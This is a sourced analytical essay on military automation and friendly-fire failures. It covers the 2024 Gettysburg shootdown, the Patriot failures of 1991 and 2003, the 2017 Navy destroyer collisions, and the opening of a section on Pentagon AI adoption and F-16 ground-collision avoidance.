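On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman from a strike on the Houthis in Yemen. It destroyed one, whose two airmen ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. Business Insider reports that the crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles, and that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

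The Navy's investigators were more critical of the Navy than Fogarty had been. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The word "Bittersweet" would have warned other units of possible fratricide, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, cites a lack of integrated training opportunities for the cruiser and its strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for subordinates pressing an objection when a superior is making a mistake.

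Several of the 1988 faults recurred. Within a few minutes, and after shortened preparation, a crew that expected an attack again mistakenly believed it was under attack. Vincennes had also deployed at short notice, leaving one fleet exercise early and missing two others designed for the Gulf, although Fogarty rated its training adequate. The complaint about backup resembles the 1988 case of the officer who said "possible COMAIR" and sat down again.

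Gettysburg had equipment faults, whereas Fogarty had found that Aegis was working exceptionally well on Vincennes. The Navy also had no control over the airliner that Vincennes shot down, but the jets belonged to Gettysburg's own strike group, which had planned their return. The correct height would have been less useful on Gettysburg too. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), one pilot was descending towards the carrier when he saw the missile rise, so a correct report of his descent would not have ruled him out as a threat.

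The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Navy called the mishaps of the Truman deployment preventable. The Navy published its findings almost a year after the Super Hornet shootdown, compared with less than seven weeks after the Vincennes shootdown in 1988. It also said that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", which is too vague for outsiders to judge those actions (The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

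### Tested for a different sea

The Navy had tested Aegis extensively before 1988, and on 3 July the radar, computers and missiles worked as the tests had indicated they would. The tests had provided much less evidence about whether a crew could distinguish an airliner from a fighter near an enemy airfield during a gun battle. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for identifying aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach farther and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

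The ship's final training had the same gap. In May 1988, near the Philippines, the crew practised picking 17 attacking aircraft out of ordinary air traffic, mostly by checking for an encrypted code that only friendly military planes carry. This check can't distinguish an enemy from an airliner, because neither has the code.

The Navy met only part of the standard for cautious adoption. It had good evidence that Aegis worked, but used it in conditions for which it had not properly tested the crew and the machine together. Crowe had a reasonable argument for sending an Aegis ship, since it offered the best defence against Iran's land-based Silkworm missiles. But the need for the ship made the missing tests more urgent, because it would operate under busy airways whether or not the Navy had tested for them.

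An incident on 8 June had also served as a warning. The frigate Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, and the pilot's turn nearly caused a collision with another civilian aircraft. Dubai protested and the American embassy apologised. The task force first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, and Vincennes's crew had them on 3 July. The supervisor checked them but didn't match the Iran Air flight, perhaps because it was 27 minutes late.

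Afterwards Fogarty suggested that live missile exercises include drones that flew like airliners among the hostile targets. The Navy could have run such a trial before the deployment with equipment it already owned.

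## The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control van, where soldiers watch the radar's tracks on screens. In 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In both years, the Army was using the system in conditions its designers had not assumed.

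### Dhahran

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2. It expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. In the Gulf War they stayed in place for long periods to guard cities and bases against Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about Mach 5. PAC-2, the version meant to stop ballistic missiles, arrived in time because the Army greatly accelerated the last stages of its development and production, according to Sherman's *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War*. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, says the system was "almost not available in time". The rush was defensible because waiting would have left the troops with little defence against Scuds.

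On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran, killing 28 people and wounding 97. It caused more American deaths than any other attack of the war, and nobody fired a Patriot at it (Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*). GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

When Patriot's radar detects a fast object, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing, and the battery has no target to fire at.

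The prediction depends on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. Each tenth therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

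A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the gate would drift.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would reduce the last figure to about 575 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because Patriot could no longer track Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous running, and the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

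The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office learned from their data that the gate had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released corrected software five days later, which is unusually fast for a military programme. This was one of six software changes it made during the conflict.

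But the office assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long, and it never worked out how long was too long. If eight hours shifted the gate by 20 per cent, and the system lost a Scud at 50 per cent, the limit was 20 hours by simple arithmetic. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The Dhahran battery must have begun its long run on about that day. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, and two restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 30 per cent.

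The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport. A message to restart the system every few hours would not have depended on transport, and the chain of command could have enforced it that day if the engineers had specified the interval.

### The reputation Patriot earned

The Army came out of the Gulf War thinking that Patriot had been a triumph. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), it first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered its estimate to 79 per cent over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel. Critics thought even these figures far too high. The dispute was still going on in 1999, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues) compared the Army's two studies with an analysis by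 two MIT scientists.

The claims affected how the Army used Patriot afterward. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley describes an Army that was "very full of itself" about the system and grew complacent. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to study the 2003 shootdowns.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war, but Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are harder to interpret. Hawley's early studies found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when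 the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use it. That changed with Scuds, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to carry out each step themselves.

### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriots' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

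In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. A Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing its pilot and navigator.

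The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). One was the criteria the Patriot computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado happened to fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

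The aircraft's identification equipment had also failed. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The RAF had procedures for flying without identification, but the crew didn't know it needed them.

The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have stopped it from replying to either query. They were probably missing because the Army had put the battery into action while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. More seriously, without that equipment the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider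 picture of the airspace. The equipment would have let others correct the crew's mistakes. The board also thought that with the wider picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, possibly because he counted from a later point. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

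US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement, and disciplined no one (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes. As with Vincennes, the mistake happened even though the crew followed the rules.

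### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In the next incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16 fighter and the pilot struck its radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, says that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site, and it records no deaths. Neither the battery nor the pilot could reliably recognise a friend, and each could treat the other's defensive behaviour as a threat.

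By then some pilots were worried about Patriots. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, named avoiding them as one of his main concerns in his last email home. On 2 April a Patriot shot him down near Karbala as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary doesn't explain how anyone confused a jet with a much faster missile.

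Hawley's 2017 account does explain it. He says electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, so there was no real one to confuse with the jet. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before anything fired. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire said, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

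The two accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is more convincing on the mechanism because it explains the speed problem, although he published it 14 years later. If he is right, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed, since interference may have misled both radars. The improvised safeguard also failed in a way that a test might have revealed. Changing the launchers' status had become equivalent to firing, and at least one person who needed to know this did not know it or forgot it under pressure.

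Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley says an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Supervising a machine

Hawley mainly argues that automation changes a person's work from operating a machine to supervising it, which is harder. An operator who picks each target himself constantly learns how the system behaves, while a supervisor watches it work correctly for hours and then has seconds to notice the one time it goes wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

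Supervising an automated system is also hard because people watch poorly when nothing happens for a long time, and repeated success makes checking seem unnecessary. Operators who rarely control the system lose the skill to take over. Supervisors also need to know the system better than operators do, because they have to judge when its software cannot handle a situation. After 1991 the Army instead shortened training and used less experienced crews, apparently believing that a more automated system needed less skilled people.

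Training concentrated on what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", such as setting up the equipment and following fixed sequences. Crews passed their evaluations by performing these drills well, so they and their commanders believed the crews were ready. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a system for crews with so little training. The crews developed automation bias in part because their instructors had taught them to trust the software and given them few examples of its mistakes.

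Hawley's remedy is better-trained supervisors, yet he doubts that people can supervise reliably at all, and in 2017 he called it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to. Training can teach a crew which tracks the software tends to misread, but it can't give them much more time or a second source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked both. The remedy therefore probably lies as much in narrower criteria, working identification equipment and good communications as in vigilance.

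### What the tests had shown

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes confused one kind of air target with another, Hawley reported in 2007. The developers did not fully fix the fault in later software, and neither training nor written procedures covered it. Many users still believed that the system could not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Testers had assumed that operators would catch the software's errors, but nobody had checked whether they could.

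The identification equipment had a similar history. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that training exercises had often shown the same weakness. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be properly fixed. One explanation is that the equipment is divided between every service's aircraft and the Army's Patriot batteries, so no single command loses enough from the fault to insist on a repair.

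Hawley had argued unsuccessfully against automatic mode in 1992. A warrant officer who investigated the shootdowns later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened, though predictions look better in hindsight and the paper was unpublished at the time. Hawley also criticized his own profession. He reviewed 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no discussion of supervision or inadequate training, the two problems that mattered most.

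Hawley also blames the Pentagon's weapons development process, which leaves realistic tests until near the end, when no money or time remains for a redesign. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise uses the 2003 shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot's defenders can point to its record in its main task, defence against ballistic missiles. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so they wanted high-altitude interceptions, which made the task harder. The board called the missile defence "a substantial success".

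*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports objections from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group. She said that Iraq had fired slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriots could not cope with its low-flying cruise missiles. Both points limit the achievement, but it still mattered because the troops under the nine missiles needed protection.

The error rate depends on what one counts. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriots had stopped them all, the same two mistakes would have given an error rate per engagement of about 2 per cent. The 18 per cent is also imprecise because it rests on only 11 cases. If the engagements were independent, the underlying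 rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 52 per cent.

Neither figure by itself shows whether a crew should have trusted an alarm. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Software that correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights can therefore be a poor guide when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it wrote that automatic operation suited "heavy missile attacks", not a month with nine missiles. Planners could not have known before the war that Iraq would fire so few, but they did know how many of their own aircraft would be flying.

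### The Army's corrections

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, made the fastest correction. After the second shootdown it forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, and Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq launched nothing more that Patriot needed to stop.

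The Army's changes took longer. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe that prevents Patriot from firing until an operator consents to each engagement. This setting replaced the workaround of putting launchers on standby. The Army also gave the battalion a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because two soldiers in a van could not follow the whole air battle. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications.

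In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq, but simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley, whose team took part, says the team came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes. The request for release barely mentioned the human errors. By early 2011, after a further test, the Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, had reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. His office, DOT&E, then followed the user test of the next software version from May 2012 to January 2013.

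If an Army test found a fault in the equipment or its software, the programme manager had to write a plan for correcting it before release, and an independent evaluator monitored the work. If the test found that crews were badly trained, the evaluator could tell the training commands, but judged that it had no authority to demand a plan. The formal process therefore tended to improve the equipment without doing much to improve the crews. In a trial with an operational unit, Hawley's team showed that training built on repeated practice with hard cases worked well. The Army let units buy the new training equipment but did little to adopt the method.

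By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming experts. Tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot's shots, although Hawley considered the wartime version of that rule impractical against ballistic missiles.

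## The 2017 US destroyer collisions

The Vincennes and Patriot crews made their mistakes in or near combat, but two American destroyers based in Japan were on routine peacetime voyages when they hit merchant ships in the summer of 2017. USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan on 17 June, and seven of its crew died. USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August, and ten died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both collisions, so outsiders can compare its findings with the Navy's own.

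### USS Fitzgerald

When two ships cross, the one that has the other on its right must keep clear. Fitzgerald was heading south at about 22 knots with three merchant ships to its right. According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the officer in charge of the bridge saw two of them on radar 12 miles away, 22 minutes before the collision. She could have slowed down or turned right to pass behind them, but she kept going because she expected the ACX Crystal to pass three-quarters of a mile behind Fitzgerald. Her deputy suggested slowing, but she thought that would make things worse. Eight minutes before the collision, Fitzgerald turned ten degrees to the right, for reasons nobody has explained. Without that turn, the ships would have missed each other by about half a mile.

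The ship had several safeguards against one officer's bad judgment, and all of them failed:

- The captain's standing orders told her to call him about any ship due to pass within three miles. She called once, an hour before the collision, and planned to report the later ships afterwards.
- The sailors at the radar screens below were supposed to track nearby ships for her. They hardly spoke to the bridge, and one was so sleepy that his supervisor made him stand up.
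- The captain had gone to his cabin at about 23:00. To "get a little more sleep", he had doubled the distance the ship could stray from its route before she had to wake him.
- The second-in-command did not trust her, but he had not told the captain. He explained that he had trusted the captain's judgment more than his own.

Fitzgerald's crew had spent the day loading ammunition, flying helicopters and launching small boats, and engineering drills were to start at 06:00. The officer in charge of the bridge had been up since 04:00 the previous morning, apart from an hour's nap. The ACX Crystal's watch officer had rested for 12.5 of the previous 24 hours, and international rules require at least ten for merchant crews. The US Navy had long-standing rest rules for its aircrew but none for its ships' crews. The rested merchant officer still never plotted the destroyer on his radar, and he turned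 too late. Fitzgerald was also harder to notice because it was not broadcasting its identity and position, although the captain's orders called for it to do so in heavy traffic.

### The McCain's touch screens

The McCain collision is more relevant to how the Navy adopts technology. In 2008 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build a new bridge system for its destroyers, with touch screens for steering and speed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the system was meant to let as few as three sailors navigate a destroyer. A traditional bridge could have a dozen or more.

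The Navy could fit the system to only three or four ships a year, which gave engineers time to correct faults on the first ships before the others received it. But a Navy database of problems with major ship systems held no report about this one until after the collision. The console and software also varied from ship to ship, as ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* explains, so a lesson from one ship might not apply to another. In 2014 officials discovered that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships, and they told crews to delete ships from the display to keep the number below that limit.

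The McCain received the system in 2016. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen had received at most an hour of instruction, and the manual on board was three years out of date. Senior commanders had waived the requirement for a specialist technician because of staff shortages. The system issued 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, mostly about steering, and the crew usually responded by restarting it.

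The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting the system's automated functions, which he and two other captains considered too complex for crowded waters. He therefore had the crew steer in a backup mode that felt more familiar. Sanchez did not realise that this removed a safeguard. In normal mode, two sailors had to confirm any transfer of steering between their stations. In backup mode, a station could take control by itself, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

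Early on 21 August the ship was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The sailor at the helm had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship by himself only six times. He was struggling to control both steering and speed, so Sanchez ordered him to keep the steering and pass speed control to the sailor at the next station.

1. During the transfer, steering moved to the next station as well. Investigators concluded that somebody had pressed the wrong control, though the sailors there denied it. Only a small box of green text on each screen showed which station was steering.
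2. The transfer also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to drift left.
3. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and called out that he had lost steering.
4. The ship has two propeller shafts, and the crew transferred them one at a time, which unlinked them. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow, the other sailor slowed only the left shaft. According to the Navy's report, which Paradies (2017) quotes, the right one kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which pushed it harder to the left.
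5. The officers thought the steering had failed and ordered the station at the stern to take over. A red button at each station took control for that station, but many of the crew believed it sent control to the stern. Sailors pressed it at both ends of the ship, and steering changed hands three times in 16 seconds.

The tanker hit the McCain three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. The steering gear had worked the whole time.

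The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their software too much, but Sanchez had the opposite problem. His distrust was reasonable after so many false alarms, but he and the other captains had worked out their remedy among themselves, without an engineer to tell them what the backup mode removed. Constant false alarms can therefore make a machine dangerous even to people who distrust it.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to weak training and bridge procedures. The board also concluded that the design of the controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the board's reasoning that sailors can see and feel the position of a mechanical throttle, feedback that a touch screen doesn't give them.

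After the collisions the Navy surveyed its crews, and their most common request was for physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran its shipbuilding programmes, called the touch-screen controls "just overly complex", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He said the Navy had no particular specification for bridge design, which left much of it to the shipbuilders. The Navy planned to refit 32 destroyers over about seven years and chose Northrop Grumman to do the work. By correcting the system, the Navy met the last part of the test for cautious adoption, but it could have learned the sailors' opinion years earlier with little effort.

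### More missions for fewer ships

Neither crew had enough time to train. Pendleton (2017) gave the Senate GAO's figures in *Navy Readiness*, a month after the McCain collision. The Navy shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017 but kept about 100 deployed throughout. The share of the fleet at sea or stationed abroad therefore rose from 30 to 36 per cent, and each ship had to do about a fifth more. The Navy managed this partly by basing more ships overseas, where they were closer to their missions and it could schedule less training time. GAO compared the planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers.

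| Share of planned time | Based in the United States | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Ready to deploy if needed | 36% | 0% |

Crews in Japan trained when they could, between or during missions. On the Japan-based cruisers and destroyers, the share of expired certifications, which confirm that a crew has shown it can do a particular job, rose from 7 per cent in January 2015 to 37 per cent in June 2017. The expired certifications included some for seamanship, and more than two-thirds were at least five months out of date.

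A ship could sail with an expired certification if headquarters approved its commanders' Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, which listed ways to reduce the danger and in effect waived the requirement for a time. A single waiver can be sensible, for example if a crew misses an inspection by a week. But the same headquarters needed the ships at sea, and no independent office had to approve the waivers, as one must for exceptions in the SUBSAFE submarine programme. After the collisions, the Navy's reviewers recommended cancelling every existing waiver, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*.

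The Navy had received repeated warnings. A panel led by retired admiral Phillip Balisle had found years earlier that smaller crews and shorter courses were harming the surface fleet. In May 2015 GAO recommended a schedule with time for training in Japan. The Pentagon agreed and reported that it had drawn one up, but in August 2017 officials admitted they were not using it. By then the Pentagon had implemented one of the 14 recommendations that Pendleton listed. GAO had also found that the Navy cut crews in the early 2000s without supporting analysis, and that some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week.

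Short training alone can't explain the collisions, since most ships on the same schedule avoided them. Still, three of the Navy's four serious accidents at sea in 2017 involved ships based in Japan, which made up only about a fifth of the ships deployed. The exception was the cruiser Lake Champlain, which hit a fishing boat in May. If every deployed ship had faced the same risk, the chance of a share that high would have been about 3 in 100. Four accidents are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits GAO's earlier warning.

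### Why nobody refused

The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) attributes decisions that headquarters made before all four accidents to the "can-do" attitude that the Berkeley researchers had noticed on carriers 30 years earlier. Under pressure, commanders, staff and crews rationalised shortcuts, and because the ships kept returning safely, their superiors assumed the earlier decisions had been right.

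Safe returns were weak evidence that a crew was fit to sail. If a tired, undertrained crew had a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident on each voyage, it would still complete 50 voyages without one about 90 per cent of the time. A rested, trained crew with a 1 in 5,000 chance would do so about 99 per cent of the time. An admiral who saw only the 50 voyages could hardly tell the two crews apart. The expired certifications were better evidence, but the waivers made them look like paperwork somebody had already handled.

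Refusing a mission also had a definite drawback, while accepting it was only possibly dangerous. A captain who refused risked losing out to rivals who said they were ready, as Sagan had warned, and the mission might simply have gone to a crew just as tired. His superiors were in much the same position with the regional commanders who asked for ships. Fitzgerald's captain gave final approval to the schedule that wore out his crew. The NTSB thought such schedules were normal for ships based in Japan, so he probably saw nothing unusual in it.

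Bad news had trouble moving up the hierarchy at every level. Fitzgerald's second-in-command kept his doubts from the captain. McCain's officers knew their steering system was unreliable, but the database for such faults had no record of it. The Pentagon told GAO that it had fixed the training schedule before any ship was following it. Orders moved down much more easily. In 2013 the Navy had recommended that crews stand watch at the same hours every day so that they could sleep regularly, but Fitzgerald's crew was still changing its hours daily when the ship collided. In September 2017, a month after the McCain collision, the Navy made fixed hours compulsory. A senior officer could have given sailors regular sleep four years earlier by making the advice an order.

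### Two reviews

Admiral Philip Davidson, the head of U.S. Fleet Forces Command, had 60 days to complete the Navy's first review. He concentrated on seamanship, training and decisions in the Pacific, and asked for "firebreaks" to stop standards from sliding when demand rose. The second, the Strategic Readiness Review, went to the Navy's civilian head, Secretary Richard Spencer. According to Defense News' *New SecNav report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017), the review team included retired admirals, junior officers and outside experts but no serving admirals. The team traced the decline to the end of the Cold War. Spencer testified to Congress (US Navy, 2018) that leaders had gradually accepted greater risk and relaxed safety standards to meet operational and financial demands.

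A Navy committee combined the two reviews and several other reports into 117 recommendations. The Navy now checks watch officers' competence, runs workshops on teamwork, and broadcasts ships' positions in heavy traffic. It also specifies 87 off-duty hours a week at sea. Merchant crews must get 77 hours of rest, but the two figures aren't equivalent because sailors also have to eat, wash and study during off-duty hours. The NTSB still accepted the rule as an adequate alternative to its own proposal.

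### The dispute over punishment

The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer who had trained the helmsmen pleaded guilty to the same offence, partly for not properly understanding the system himself. The Navy charged Fitzgerald's captain but dropped the case. Stars and Stripes' *National Transportation Safety Board report echoes Navy's findings on Fitzgerald collision* reports that the Navy censured him and let him retire.

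The Navy's spokesman blamed the McCain collision on complacency and disregard for the rules, and some evidence supported him. Sanchez had ignored two officers' advice to put more sailors on watch before entering the strait because he wanted to give the crew another hour's sleep. But the Navy later ordered every destroyer with the new system to split steering and speed control between two sailors, as Sanchez had done. It also admitted that the instructions on the McCain's bridge didn't explain clearly how to transfer control. Miller and colleagues found that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences.

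The Navy did dismiss or force out five commanders above Sanchez, four of them admirals. The Strategic Readiness Review called individual accountability on its own "insufficient and hollow", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases High Level Readiness Review*. But The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* argues that the review's vague wording lets senior leaders off, because it describes standards slipping without naming the people who lowered them. Both criticisms seem right, because a court-martial couldn't have given the Japan-based ships time to train, and a review that names nobody gives future admirals little reason to turn down requests for ships.

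### Crews after the reforms

The reforms gave sailors more hours off duty, but the Navy was still short of people to stand watch in their place. In 2021 GAO reported that ships had about 15 per cent fewer enlisted sailors than they required, and that few officers were getting enough sleep. In 2024 it reported that the Navy lacked nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors for its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines. Most of the executive officers it surveyed said that crew shortages made repairs at sea harder.

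## The Pentagon's adoption of AI since 2017

The Navy installed a confusing bridge system on its destroyers without checking whether sailors could use it, but critics of the Pentagon's work on AI more often complain that it moves too slowly. Whether that slowness was prudent depends on what the Pentagon learned during the delays. Its pace can also vary widely between programmes. Software that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground took about 30 years to reach squadrons, while Project Maven, which began by picking out objects in drone video, reached analysts in the Middle East after eight months.

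### Ground-collision avoidance

Flying into the ground caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilots' deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Some pilots lost their bearings, and others passed out when a hard turn drained the blood from their brains. The Air Force fitted six warning systems over the years, but the accident rate did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the alarms often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off.

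The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can take control from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and constantly calculates a path for pulling up. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to recover, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands back control. Hobbs and Li (2023) note in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system uses no machine learning, but it is still relevant to AI because it overrides a person when a mistake could kill.

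| Period | Work on the system | Evidence gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s to early 1990s | Air Force engineers develop it until it works | Much |
| Early 1990s to 2003 | The Air Force halts the programme | None |
| 2003 to 2010 | A doctor corrects the accident statistics; engineers rework the software and make 103 test flights | Much |
| 2010 to 2014 | The F-16 programme office prepares the software for the fleet | Some |
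| After 2014 | Older F-16s wait for digital flight-control hardware | Little |

The halt is the hardest part to defend. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the Air Force stopped the programme because of a study of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study counted crashes but not hours flown, so it couldn't show how often any kind of crash happened. Mapes collected the flying hours and found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. He calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

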